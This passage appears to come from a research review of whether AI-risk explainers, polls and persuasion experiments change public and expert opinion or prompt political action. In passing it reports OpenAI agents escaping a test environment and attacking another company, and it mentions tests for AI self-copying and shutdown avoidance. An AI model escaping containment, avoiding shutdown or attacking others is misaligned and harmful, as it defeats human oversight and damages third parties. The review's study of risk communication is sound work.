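Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about inequality. If fear of death were the main obstacle, they should have done about as badly as messages about extinction. Messages about children also did well, even though people in the focus groups kept bringing up teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. Other people's deaths may not trigger the same defences as one's own, but a weapon of mass destruction threatens everybody.

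The connection to people's own lives explains more, but not everything. People aged 65 and over with adult children were among the most responsive to messages about jobs, although many of them must have retired. Messages about children came second among people who had none. These participants may have been thinking of their families, or they may have found the harms easy to believe. People have little opportunity to misjudge exponential growth in a one-sentence message.

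Trippenbach and colleagues also have to explain *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about mass death in a nuclear war, which they count as a success in changing public opinion. They argue that nuclear war wasn't an abstract idea in 1983, because everybody had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions of people remembered the Second World War. This is reasonable, but it suggests that people can cope with a message about mass death if they have reason to think it could happen.

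Ordinary disbelief may therefore be a better explanation than any of the three. In the headline experiments described in the previous section, Hoes and Gilardi found that people thought AI was less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than to cause immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. But they rated the two about equally serious if they did happen. People too frightened to think about extinction might have played down its seriousness as well.

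A message about the future can also be concrete. In the study described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, the most compelling story was about one identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It was the only hypothetical story, and the rest came from news reports. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, a future death from a weapon that didn't exist should have made a poor story. It probably worked because it focused on one victim, whereas a message about extinction is about everyone.

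### Warnings from executives and a real incident

If disbelief is the problem, a real example should help. Engagious, a research firm, found some evidence for this in the summer of 2026. It ran dial tests in focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people listen to a script and turn a dial up or down to show how they feel about each part.

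In July, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Both reactions make sense, because these executives know more about their systems than almost anybody, but it is fair to wonder why they keep building something they consider so dangerous. An appeal to expert opinion had also done badly in the AI Impacts polls.

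By August, more details had emerged about the incident in which OpenAI systems got out of a test environment and attacked another company. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of what had happened. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, both liberals and conservatives stopped seeing catastrophic risk as implausible fearmongering.

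This is encouraging for makers of explainers, but the evidence is thin. Engagious gives no scores and doesn't report how many people took part, and the participants heard the script in small groups where they could influence one another. The August script also admitted that the subject sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with a more popular one that AI is dehumanising. These changes could have made people more receptive too. The incident shows that an AI system can escape and do damage, which falls far short of showing that one could kill everybody.

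Engagious recommends talking first about present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then about the incident, and finally about catastrophe and regulation. This seems sensible, since people may trust a speaker more after hearing something they already believe. But Engagious doesn't report testing the same material in a different order, so the order may not matter.

Participants in the July groups supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks, which is perhaps the most useful result for campaigners. The policies in the final script included government testing of AI systems, mandatory reports of worrying incidents and a way to shut systems down in a crisis. Conservatives preferred such specific measures to "more regulation" in general. A campaign for these measures may not need to convince anybody that extinction is likely, but a campaign for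 a complete halt to superintelligence probably would, because people would have to give up far more under a halt than under a testing requirement.

### The distraction argument

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argued against talk of extinction in *Scientific American* in 2023, and *Nature* published a similar editorial that year. As Hoes and Gilardi summarise the argument, stories about what AI might do one day divert attention from what it demonstrably does now, such as reproducing social biases or making deepfake pornography easy to produce. Such stories also benefit technology companies. A company that warns of all-powerful machines is advertising how powerful its products might become, and legislators who spend their time on hypothetical systems have less time to regulate the ones already on sale.

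The argument can hold even if extinction is a real risk, because journalists, legislators and donors have limited time and money and could give that risk too much of both. Someone who has lost a job or a benefit payment because of a faulty algorithm might fairly resent hearing that the real problem lies in the future.

Hoes and Gilardi tested one consequence of this argument. If talk of existential risk distracts people, reading about it should make them less concerned about immediate harms. They ran their experiments in February, May and June 2024, with 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 participants. All the participants were American except for half of those in the May experiment, who were British. Participants rated how capable AI was of causing various immediate harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be. The table compares people who had read five headlines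 about existential risk with people who had read none.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Clear after correction for many tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Seriousness | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
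| Seriousness | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

If talk of extinction distracted people from present harms, the seven numbers should be negative, but six are positive. The exception is a 0.42-point drop in seriousness, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction. It deserves some attention because people might well find a biased hiring program less serious after reading about extinction. But the larger June experiment did not show the same drop, and its published results would be hard to reconcile with a true drop of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale.

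A few headlines about extinction probably don't make people care much less about present harms, at least not right away. If anything, they may make people slightly more suspicious of AI in general.

Even if these findings are right, talk of extinction could still crowd out present harms in newspapers and parliaments. The comparison group in the experiments read no headlines at all, so the extinction headlines didn't replace anything. In a real newspaper, an article about extinction may take the place of one about biased software, which readers then never see. A fairer test of that kind of distraction would compare people who read about extinction with people who read about immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi had both groups, but their main test of distraction doesn't compare them. Surveys of people on Prolific also can't show how a legislature spends its time.

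Extinction doesn't obviously dominate the wider conversation, either. In *Memes > Doom*, videos about existential risk got far fewer views than complaints about art theft or deepfakes. Blue Rose Research (2026) found that Americans ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance, so both kinds of risk may lose more attention to the cost of living than to each other. Critics can also use companies' warnings. In *Expert Comment*, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) respond to them by arguing that the public should demand more than promises of economic growth.

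People who disagree about extinction sometimes give similar advice about talking to the public, though for different reasons. AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry AI activists rethink their strategy* includes a call to present AI as something that affects people's material lives rather than an abstract technology. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises communicators to move away from stories of inevitable harm, so that the public can see that better design could reduce bias and help marginalised communities. Trippenbach and colleagues want to start with jobs and children because they hope that anger about present harms will produce safety tests, independent audits and liability rules that would also help to prevent a catastrophe.

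That could happen, since a law that requires companies to test chatbots before release might also catch more dangerous behaviour. But this approach creates the opposite risk, that present harms crowd out extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues recognise that a campaign about children could stall at age restrictions or parental controls. Parents who had won those measures might reasonably consider the problem solved, particularly if nobody had told them about the risk of extinction.

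## Do changed views last and lead to political action?

Someone who finishes a video more worried about AI may still have no effect on policy. The worry may fade within a month, or it may last but matter less to them than other issues. Even if they care a great deal, they may not contact anyone, and a politician who does hear from them may do nothing. Researchers have studied all four possibilities on other subjects, but their studies of AI risk have mostly measured only the initial change of opinion.

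### How quickly persuasion fades

The Existential Risk Observatory, AI Impacts and the organisers of the Harvard talk all asked their final questions straight after people had seen the content, so their results can't show whether anyone still felt the same a month later.

In 2006, the Texas governor's re-election campaign let researchers randomly choose when about $2 million of television advertisements would start in each media market and how heavily they would run. The researchers tracked the effects by interviewing about 1,000 registered voters a day. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) reports that the advertisements strongly increased support for the governor, but that most of the effect disappeared within about a week.

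The effects of written arguments seem to last longer. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) randomly assigned people to read one of five opinion articles or none. Readers moved about half a point towards the author's view on a seven-point scale, and the researchers could still detect an effect a month later.

A 40-minute explainer is more like an opinion article than a campaign advertisement, because it gives reasons that most of its audience hasn't already heard many times. Some of its effect may therefore last for weeks. After that, the effect probably depends on what else people see and hear, such as more videos recommended by YouTube or a colleague saying that AI risk is all hype.

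### What two famous films achieved

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Trippenbach and colleagues count it as a success, but *Before and After The Day After* (Adams and colleagues, 1986) compared polls taken before and after the broadcast and found surprisingly little change in opinions. Most viewers presumably already thought that nuclear war would be terrible.

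The most important viewer of *The Day After* may have been Ronald Reagan, who watched a tape at Camp David in October 1983. He wrote in his diary that it was "very effective" and left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a whole class of missiles. It is unclear whether the film contributed to this, because Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years, and in the same autumn the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner and a NATO exercise alarmed Soviet leaders. If the film did influence policy, it may have done so by affecting Reagan directly rather than through its audience of 100 million.

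Researchers have better evidence on *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 documentary about climate change. *"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases* (Nolan, 2010) compared cinemagoers surveyed just before the film with others surveyed just after. Those surveyed afterwards knew more about the causes of global warming, were more concerned and were more willing to cut their emissions. In a second study, students' willingness to cut emissions had not led to action a month later.

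*The Al Gore Effect* (Jacobsen, 2011) examined purchases of carbon offsets, which are voluntary payments that fund emission cuts elsewhere. In the two months after the release of *An Inconvenient Truth*, purchases in areas within ten miles of a cinema showing the film rose by 50% relative to areas further away. Buying patterns in the two kinds of area were similar at other times, which makes it more believable that the film caused the difference. There was little sign that these buyers bought offsets again a year later.

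Nolan's and Jacobsen's results can be reconciled. Very few people bought carbon offsets in 2006, so a handful of new buyers in each area could produce a large percentage increase without showing up in a survey of students. An AI explainer might similarly prompt a small minority to act once, soon after watching it. That would help a campaign with a vote next week more than one that needs years of pressure.

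### Worried, but about other things

In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters that ended on 3 June 2026, 27% said that AI was likely to make humanity extinct, and 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, adds that 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI that high. Only about 2% therefore did both. This makes it possible to compare voters who expected extinction with everyone else:

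$$\frac{27 - 25}{27} \approx 7\% \qquad \frac{6 - 2}{100 - 27} \approx 5\%$$

About 7% of the voters who expected extinction put AI in their top two priorities, compared with about 5% of the others. The published figures are rounded, so even this small gap is uncertain. If an explainer persuaded another 7% of the electorate that extinction was likely, and they then prioritized AI as often as the people who already thought so, the share of voters with AI in their top two would rise by about a tenth of a percentage point.

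Perhaps many of these voters don't really believe what they told the pollster. Someone who expected everyone to die would presumably rank that above health care. Others may believe it but think the danger is far off, or that no government could prevent it. Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical to voters until they see AI affect their lives, and that opinion can then move quickly. He compares it to abortion, where polls gave little warning of how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans in 2022.

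Internet searches fit this explanation. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the 2023 statement on extinction risk and an international summit on AI safety. Searches for "AI regulation" were also close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Stories about a few identifiable victims seem to have prompted more searches about regulation than years of warnings had.

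### Changing minds and getting signatures

The best recent evidence on political action comes from conversations with chatbots. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Each participant talked to an AI model for about seven minutes. In the treatment groups, the model tried to persuade them to sign one of eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In the control group, it talked about something unrelated to politics. Signing took some effort, since people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates.

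The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed petitions by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They changed opinions much less, raising support for the petitions by only 0.15 standard deviations in the second experiment.

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked whether the approaches that changed the most opinions got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of AI models and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. A perfect correlation would be 1, and neither result was distinguishable from zero.

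One strategy was to instruct the model to give people plenty of information about the issue. Of the eight strategies, it changed opinions the most but raised the signing rate the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan how they would act raised the rate by 21.2 points, and combining all the strategies raised it by 23.7. How much participants said they had learned correlated closely with the effect on their opinions but not with the effect on signing.

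These correlations compare versions of the conversation, not individual people, so they don't show that a person's beliefs are unrelated to what they sign. They also rest on very few data points. With 15 versions, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight versions the range is even wider. All eight strategies also got fairly similar numbers of signatures, so there was little variation for opinions to predict.

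They also found that the conversations changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the petition, but produced signatures mostly among people who already had. This finding may matter more to makers of explainers. If most viewers of the small channel Siliconversations already agreed with it, this pattern would help explain why it prompted so many emails. A video can therefore change minds or generate letters without doing both.

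The size of the effects probably doesn't carry over to video. A chatbot can answer objections and ask again when someone hesitates, while a video makes the same appeal to everyone and viewers can close it. Hackenburg and colleagues also paid their participants and measured the results immediately, and signing a petition is much easier than visiting a legislator's office. The general lesson that opinion surveys are a poor substitute for counting what people do is more likely to hold. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle to using AI this way is getting people to engage at all, a problem that popular videos have at least solved.

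### How politicians respond

Letters and calls can influence legislators. Bergan and Cole (2015), in *Call Your Legislator*, randomly chose which of Michigan's 148 state legislators would get calls from constituents during a campaign for an anti-bullying bill. The calls raised the probability of a vote for the bill by about 12 percentage points, though the estimate is rough with so few legislators. A state legislator may also notice a few calls more than a member of Congress would, and a law that slowed AI development would face far richer opponents than the anti-bullying bill did.

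No comparable experiment exists for AI, so ControlAI can't show how many British lawmakers its viewers' messages persuaded. It could find out in its next campaign by advertising in a random half of the constituencies and comparing how the lawmakers in each half respond.

Some politicians read the material themselves. Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked about a pause in AI development, Vance worried that China might not pause too. The scenario describes a race between the United States and China, so a reader can accept much of it and conclude that America should try to win. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in 2026 Donald Trump was still giving competition with China as a reason not to slow down. Explainers can reach powerful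 people, as *The Day After* did, but those people may not draw the intended conclusion.

Other politicians have called for a slowdown. In the week after Coxon's resignation, Senator Chris Van Hollen said that the country needed to "pump the brakes" and introduce mandatory safeguards, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Campaigners want this kind of response, but he could have been reacting to the resignation, the poll or his constituents' worries about jobs.

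Public opinion gives politicians less reason to act than the polls might suggest. About eight in ten Americans say it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but Ortutay and Sanders report that few think either party handles AI better. Voters who can't tell the parties apart on AI have no obvious way to reward one of them for its handling of the issue. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours argues in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026) that most people already agree with campaigners, but that AI risk would have to become one of the country's top two or three priorities before the government did something as drastic as stopping a race to superintelligence.

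There is even less evidence about the best-known recent film and book. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit whose founders appear in *The AI Doc*, has a page about the film that offers viewers a discussion guide, a list of policies and a movement to join. The nonprofit could count how many people take up each offer, but no published study appears to have measured what viewers did after seeing the film. For *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the only figures come from the Harvard talk, where most of the audience already agreed with Soares before he spoke.

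### National opinion since 2023

The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will end the human race. In April 2023, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. That share was 43% in November 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and fell to 36% in late 2024 (MarketingProfs). It was 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June (YouGov, 2025).

The belief that AI does more harm than good shows a similar dip (Gallup, 2026), as does employed people's concern that AI may make their jobs obsolete (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

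| Share of Americans who | 2023 | Late 2024 or 2025 | Most recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% | 36% | 43% (June 2025) |
| Say AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% | 31% | 39% (May 2026) |
| Have a job and fear AI may make it obsolete (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 24% | 21% | 30% (March 2026) |

Public worry did not rise steadily as explainers came out. In the first two rows, it fell by nine or ten points while explainers kept appearing. It then began to rise again before the two most prominent explainers of 2025 were released. YouGov finished its June survey on the 30th, the *AI 2027* video came out in July, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* followed in September. The increase from 37% to 43% is also only just larger than the margin of error on the difference, which is nearly 6 points.

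By 2026 a political gap in concern about AI had opened. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Explainers could have caused the gap if mostly liberals watched them. A simpler explanation is that liberals became more suspicious of AI as a Republican president opposed regulating it. Campaigners who want support from both parties have some reason to worry about the trend, even if it raises the national average level of concern.

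Public opinion of AI had grown more negative well before Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that recruited participants at random. In one, which the Pew Research Center finished ten weeks before the resignation, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. That is a ratio of more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021, when Pew used slightly different wording.

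Coxon's post certainly got people's attention. He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him, as Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports. Five days after the resignation, Tom's Guide observed that everyone was suddenly talking about AI killing people. How much this changed opinions is harder to say, because the polls before and after it asked different questions:

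- In October 2025, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).
- In Jain's poll of June 2026, 27% of voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI.
- In mid-September 2026, 63% feared that AI could end humanity, in the poll that Common Dreams reported.
- Later that month, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

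The wording probably explains much of the apparent near-tripling of fear in the four months between the second and fourth of these. A person can think extinction unlikely and still be very concerned that it is possible, just as people worry about house fires they don't expect to have. Some real increase is still likely, since YouGov titled its poll of 18 to 21 September *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*.

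How important voters consider AI seems to have changed less. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the economy, health care and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities seven weeks after the resignation. AI did become prominent in some midterm races, but largely because of data centres. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans preferred to slow AI development rather than stop it.

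### Separating explainers from everything else

*The AI Doc* opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. It was on Netflix by 15 September, as the Center for Humane Technology announced. In between, OpenAI's agents attacked another company, and Coxon resigned a week before the announcement. Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026) notes that several such incidents had alarmed people who study AI since the film's release. Comparing a poll from March with one from October would therefore not separate the film's effect from those of the hacks and the resignation.

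Simon also found in *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0* that mentions of AI in more than 1,600 English-language news outlets surged in 2025. Meanwhile, people were forming opinions from their own experience. Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll found that Americans were using AI more but had become more negative about it. Greater use doesn't obviously explain this change, since 51% of weekly users in YouGov's June 2025 survey expected AI to have a positive effect on society, about twice the share among all Americans. But those users may have liked AI to begin with, and using a chatbot at home is different from watching an employer replace colleagues with one. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, found that the share of workers who worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose seven points in a year, to 27%.

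Comparing people who watched an explainer with people who didn't would not solve the problem. Someone frightened by Coxon's post might look for a video about it, and would then be more worried than the average non-viewer even if the video had no effect. Years of explainers may also have made the public more willing to take Coxon seriously, in which case they caused some of the change in polls that would be attributed to the resignation.

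A randomised invitation would separate them better. Researchers could recruit a large group of people, offer a random half free access to *The AI Doc*, and ask everyone about their views, their priorities and any letters they had sent three months later. Both halves would live through the same news and incidents. The difficulty is that many people would ignore the offer. If 30% of the invited group watched the film because of it, and the film changed the answers of 7% of those viewers, the difference between the two halves would be only about 2 points:

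$$0.30 \times 7 = 2.1$$

Researchers would need nearly 9,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. Paying people enough that 90% watched would reduce this to about 1,000 per group, but most viewers would then be people who would never have chosen the film themselves.

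## Do explainers change the views of AI researchers?

In 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, talked to 97 AI researchers about the dangers of advanced AI. Months later, about half of those who answered a follow-up email said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs. No published study appears to have found a similar effect from a text or video. Researchers' opinions matter more than most people's because researchers decide what to build, and politicians and journalists ask them whether the danger is real. Their opinions may also be harder to change, since most researchers already have views about what AI can do.

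### An hour of conversation

Gates found 92 of the 97 researchers through their papers for NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and chose the other five on recommendation. According to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, which covers the first 11 conversations Gates published, Gates emailed strangers, paid them to take part and talked to them on Zoom for 40 to 60 minutes.

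Gates asked the researchers when, if ever, AI would be able to do every human job, including a scientist's or a chief executive's. Gates then presented the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended and that they will have a reason to stop people from switching them off. The researchers said whether each argument seemed valid, and Gates discussed their objections with them. These conversations were much like an explainer delivered in person, except that the audience could respond.

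Three quarters of the researchers thought humanity would eventually build such general AI, while 22% thought it never would. The researchers were split on both arguments. Some expected ordinary development to solve the alignment problem, or testing to catch faults before release. Others pointed out that people's goals conflict too, and that society copes. Of the researchers, 76% had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

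Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of them two yes-or-no questions. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) reports that of the 82 who replied, 51% (about 42 people) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% (about 12) said it led them to do something new at work. If the conversations averaged 50 minutes, Gates spent less than two hours talking for each person who reported a lasting effect. That would be an excellent use of time, even counting the time spent finding and paying participants.

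However, the researchers were asked whether their beliefs had changed, not how. A researcher could truthfully answer yes after deciding that the argument was weaker than they had thought, or after simply learning that alignment was a research field. Graham and Coppock's work suggests that people often answer questions about attitude change incorrectly. The researchers were also replying to a friendly interviewer who had paid them, and Gates had no comparison group that spent an hour discussing something else.

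The answers were at least fairly consistent. Researchers who said during the interview that they had changed their mind were much more likely to report a lasting effect later, with a correlation of 0.49 among 50 people. Of the 58 people who answered the interview question, 24 (41%) said they had changed their mind. But Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have done so. If none of the other 39 interviewees had changed their mind, the share would fall to 25%.

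Gates found almost nothing else that predicted a lasting effect. Researchers who thought the arguments valid at the time were no more likely to report a lasting effect than those who didn't. None of the people who did something new at work had said in the interview that they were interested in alignment research, which Gates found strange. In the petition experiments, there was likewise little link between changing opinions and prompting action.

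Gates believes that changing an established researcher's mind takes more individual effort than people expect, and compares it to therapy, where the relationship matters as well as the arguments. A video can't adapt to each viewer.

### Which texts researchers like

Gates and Collin Burns then tested material closer to an explainer. They chose authors at random from three leading machine-learning conferences and showed them several introductions to AI safety. The 28 who took part rated each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

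*More Is Different for AI*, a series of blog posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, got the best ratings overall. A recorded talk by Gates and an article by Sam Bowman came next, followed by pieces by John Schulman and Stuart Russell. Participants tended not to like an article by Ajeya Cotra, and they liked a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith least. Cotra's and Carlsmith's pieces were popular among effective altruists, so the people most likely to recommend an introduction were recommending pieces that didn't suit this audience.

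Gates and Burns concluded that researchers preferred technical texts by other machine-learning researchers. In written comments, participants said they wanted to hear from people in their field and see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear or existential risk.

This is useful advice for getting researchers to finish an article, but it doesn't show which article would change their minds. Gates and Burns didn't ask participants what they thought about the risk before and after reading. A commenter pointed out that a text that didn't mention AI risk could have won. Steinhardt's series is fairly close to such a text. It mostly argues that larger AI systems behave in unexpected ways and discusses the danger only in part of its last post, so researchers could easily agree with it without becoming more worried. AI Impacts had a similar problem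 when members of the public rated an irrelevant argument about AI and music as one of the most compelling.

Another commenter guessed that a typical researcher would read Steinhardt's posts and carry on as before, whereas someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment was a real subject. A third thought an uncontroversial text might start researchers thinking, and that they might then reach the more worrying conclusions themselves, perhaps a year later. Both outcomes are plausible, and finding out which is more common would require a study that followed readers for months.

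Gates's talk is an exception to the general pattern. It did well even though it is about alignment and existential risk throughout and Gates is not a machine-learning researcher. Perhaps this is because it reported what other researchers had said in the interviews and responded to their objections. Participants may also have been polite because Gates had not yet paid them, though they were happy to criticise other things. With only 28 participants, small differences in the ratings mean little. One commenter suggested showing researchers the same texts under different authors' names, to test how much of the preference is for the content and how much is for the author's reputation.

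### Eight weeks of argument

An explainer may fail because it is too short, or because the audience can't question it. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran a project without either limit. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024) describes the project, which brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group were experts in AI or related subjects, recommended mainly by people in effective altruism. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, and the other two were experts. The project is therefore only indirect evidence about AI researchers.

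The participants read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and on video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, 120 times the length of a 40-minute explainer. Over the eight weeks, the median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median worried participant's estimate fell from 25% to 20%.

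Even the 5-point fall was not entirely due to the arguments. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release. They thought a catastrophe was less likely if more people were trying to prevent it. A successful public campaign could therefore reduce the p(doom) of experts who already accept the argument.

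Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the deadlock. Both groups gave around a 90% chance that AI will outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. Their estimates of the chance that AI will do humanity severe harm within the next thousand years were also close, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group. These sceptics would already have agreed with most of an explainer focused on showing that AI will become very powerful.

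The sceptics and the worried group disagreed about how fast things would happen and what counts as evidence. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been bad for other species.

The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, or a similar group would discover dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close only about 1.2 points of a gap of 22.7. One of its illustrations shows why the number is so small. A sceptic starts with a 1% estimate of catastrophe and thinks that a certain warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing. The estimate would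 rise to 3.37% if the sign appeared and fall to 0.41% if it didn't:

$$0.20 \times 3.37\% + 0.80 \times 0.41\% \approx 1\%$$

The warning sign would more than triple this person's estimate but leave it far below 20%.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the project in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). Such small changes may have more to do with this kind of debate than with AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes collaborations between scholars on opposite sides of various disputes. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and most of the rest said it was complicated. The institute had also chosen people because they disagreed strongly, and an average researcher with no firm opinion might be easier to persuade.

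The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory, but they had few to look at in 2023. The same people might answer quite differently after the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in 2026.

### Four readings for experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) comes closest to a proper test of explainers on AI researchers. Field emailed 1,090 people with machine-learning experience, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 answered. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale of 1 to 5, before and after reading a short passage.

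Field assigned the four passages at random. The first was Russell's summary of the alignment problem. The second was from *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, the computer scientist Bill Joy's warning about several technologies. The third was from *Situational Awareness*, in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a dramatic near future. The fourth, a WIRED article about preventing the misuse of AI, didn't mention existential risk and served as the comparison.

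After reading, participants agreed slightly less that catastrophic risks are overstated and slightly more that AI researchers should be concerned about them. But these changes could have been due to chance, and the passages had similar effects. Participants found Russell's passage the most convincing. One participant dismissed the passage they read as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and others objected to forecasts that extended a line on a graph, much like the complaints in Gates and Burns's pilot.

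Experts may have firm worldviews that are hard to change, as Field thinks these results show, but the study was too small to establish that. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each passage. With groups that small, the average ratings for two passages would have to differ by about 0.7 points to be clearly distinguishable from chance. When Hoes and Gilardi tested headlines about existential risk on the public, they found a difference of 0.28 on a scale of the same length. Comparing each person's two answers makes Field's test more sensitive, but it could still easily have missed an effect of that size. The Harvard talk had only ten self-described experts, which is also too few to show whether experts' views are hard to change.

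Field's other main finding is that many experts didn't know basic ideas in AI safety. For example, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The term refers to the step in the usual argument about AI systems seeking power. (Field's abstract says only 21% had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it at least fairly well.) Participants who knew less about the idea were more likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement.

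If so, explainers should be very effective with researchers. But the evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so differences in knowledge accounted for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Worry may also lead people to read about AI safety, rather than reading about it making them worry.

The safety researchers in the sample also make the results harder to interpret, because they know the terms and already worry about AI risk. Among participants familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. The first group had roughly 26 people, so about four of them agreed. If ten of the 26 were safety researchers and none of those ten agreed, then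 four of the remaining 16 did, or 25%, which is not clearly different from 41% in such a small group.

Field also found that the most worried participants knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, which a sceptic could use to argue that worry comes from unfamiliarity with how AI works. The forecasting project is a better guide to whether understanding changes views, because its sceptics understood the arguments and still rejected them.

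Among Field's participants, 77% agreed that AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought those risks overstated. An explainer aimed at researchers may therefore have the more technical task of explaining why the risk is larger or closer than they think, rather than convincing them that it deserves attention.

### What researchers say changed their minds

Prominent researchers who explain why they became worried about AI rarely credit a video or an article. Geoffrey Hinton told The New York Times in May 2023, after leaving Google, that he used to think AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away. "Obviously, I no longer think that," he said. Yoshua Bengio has attributed his change of view to the release of ChatGPT and to thoughts about his young grandson's future. He has also said he should have seen the danger earlier but hadn't paid it much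 attention.

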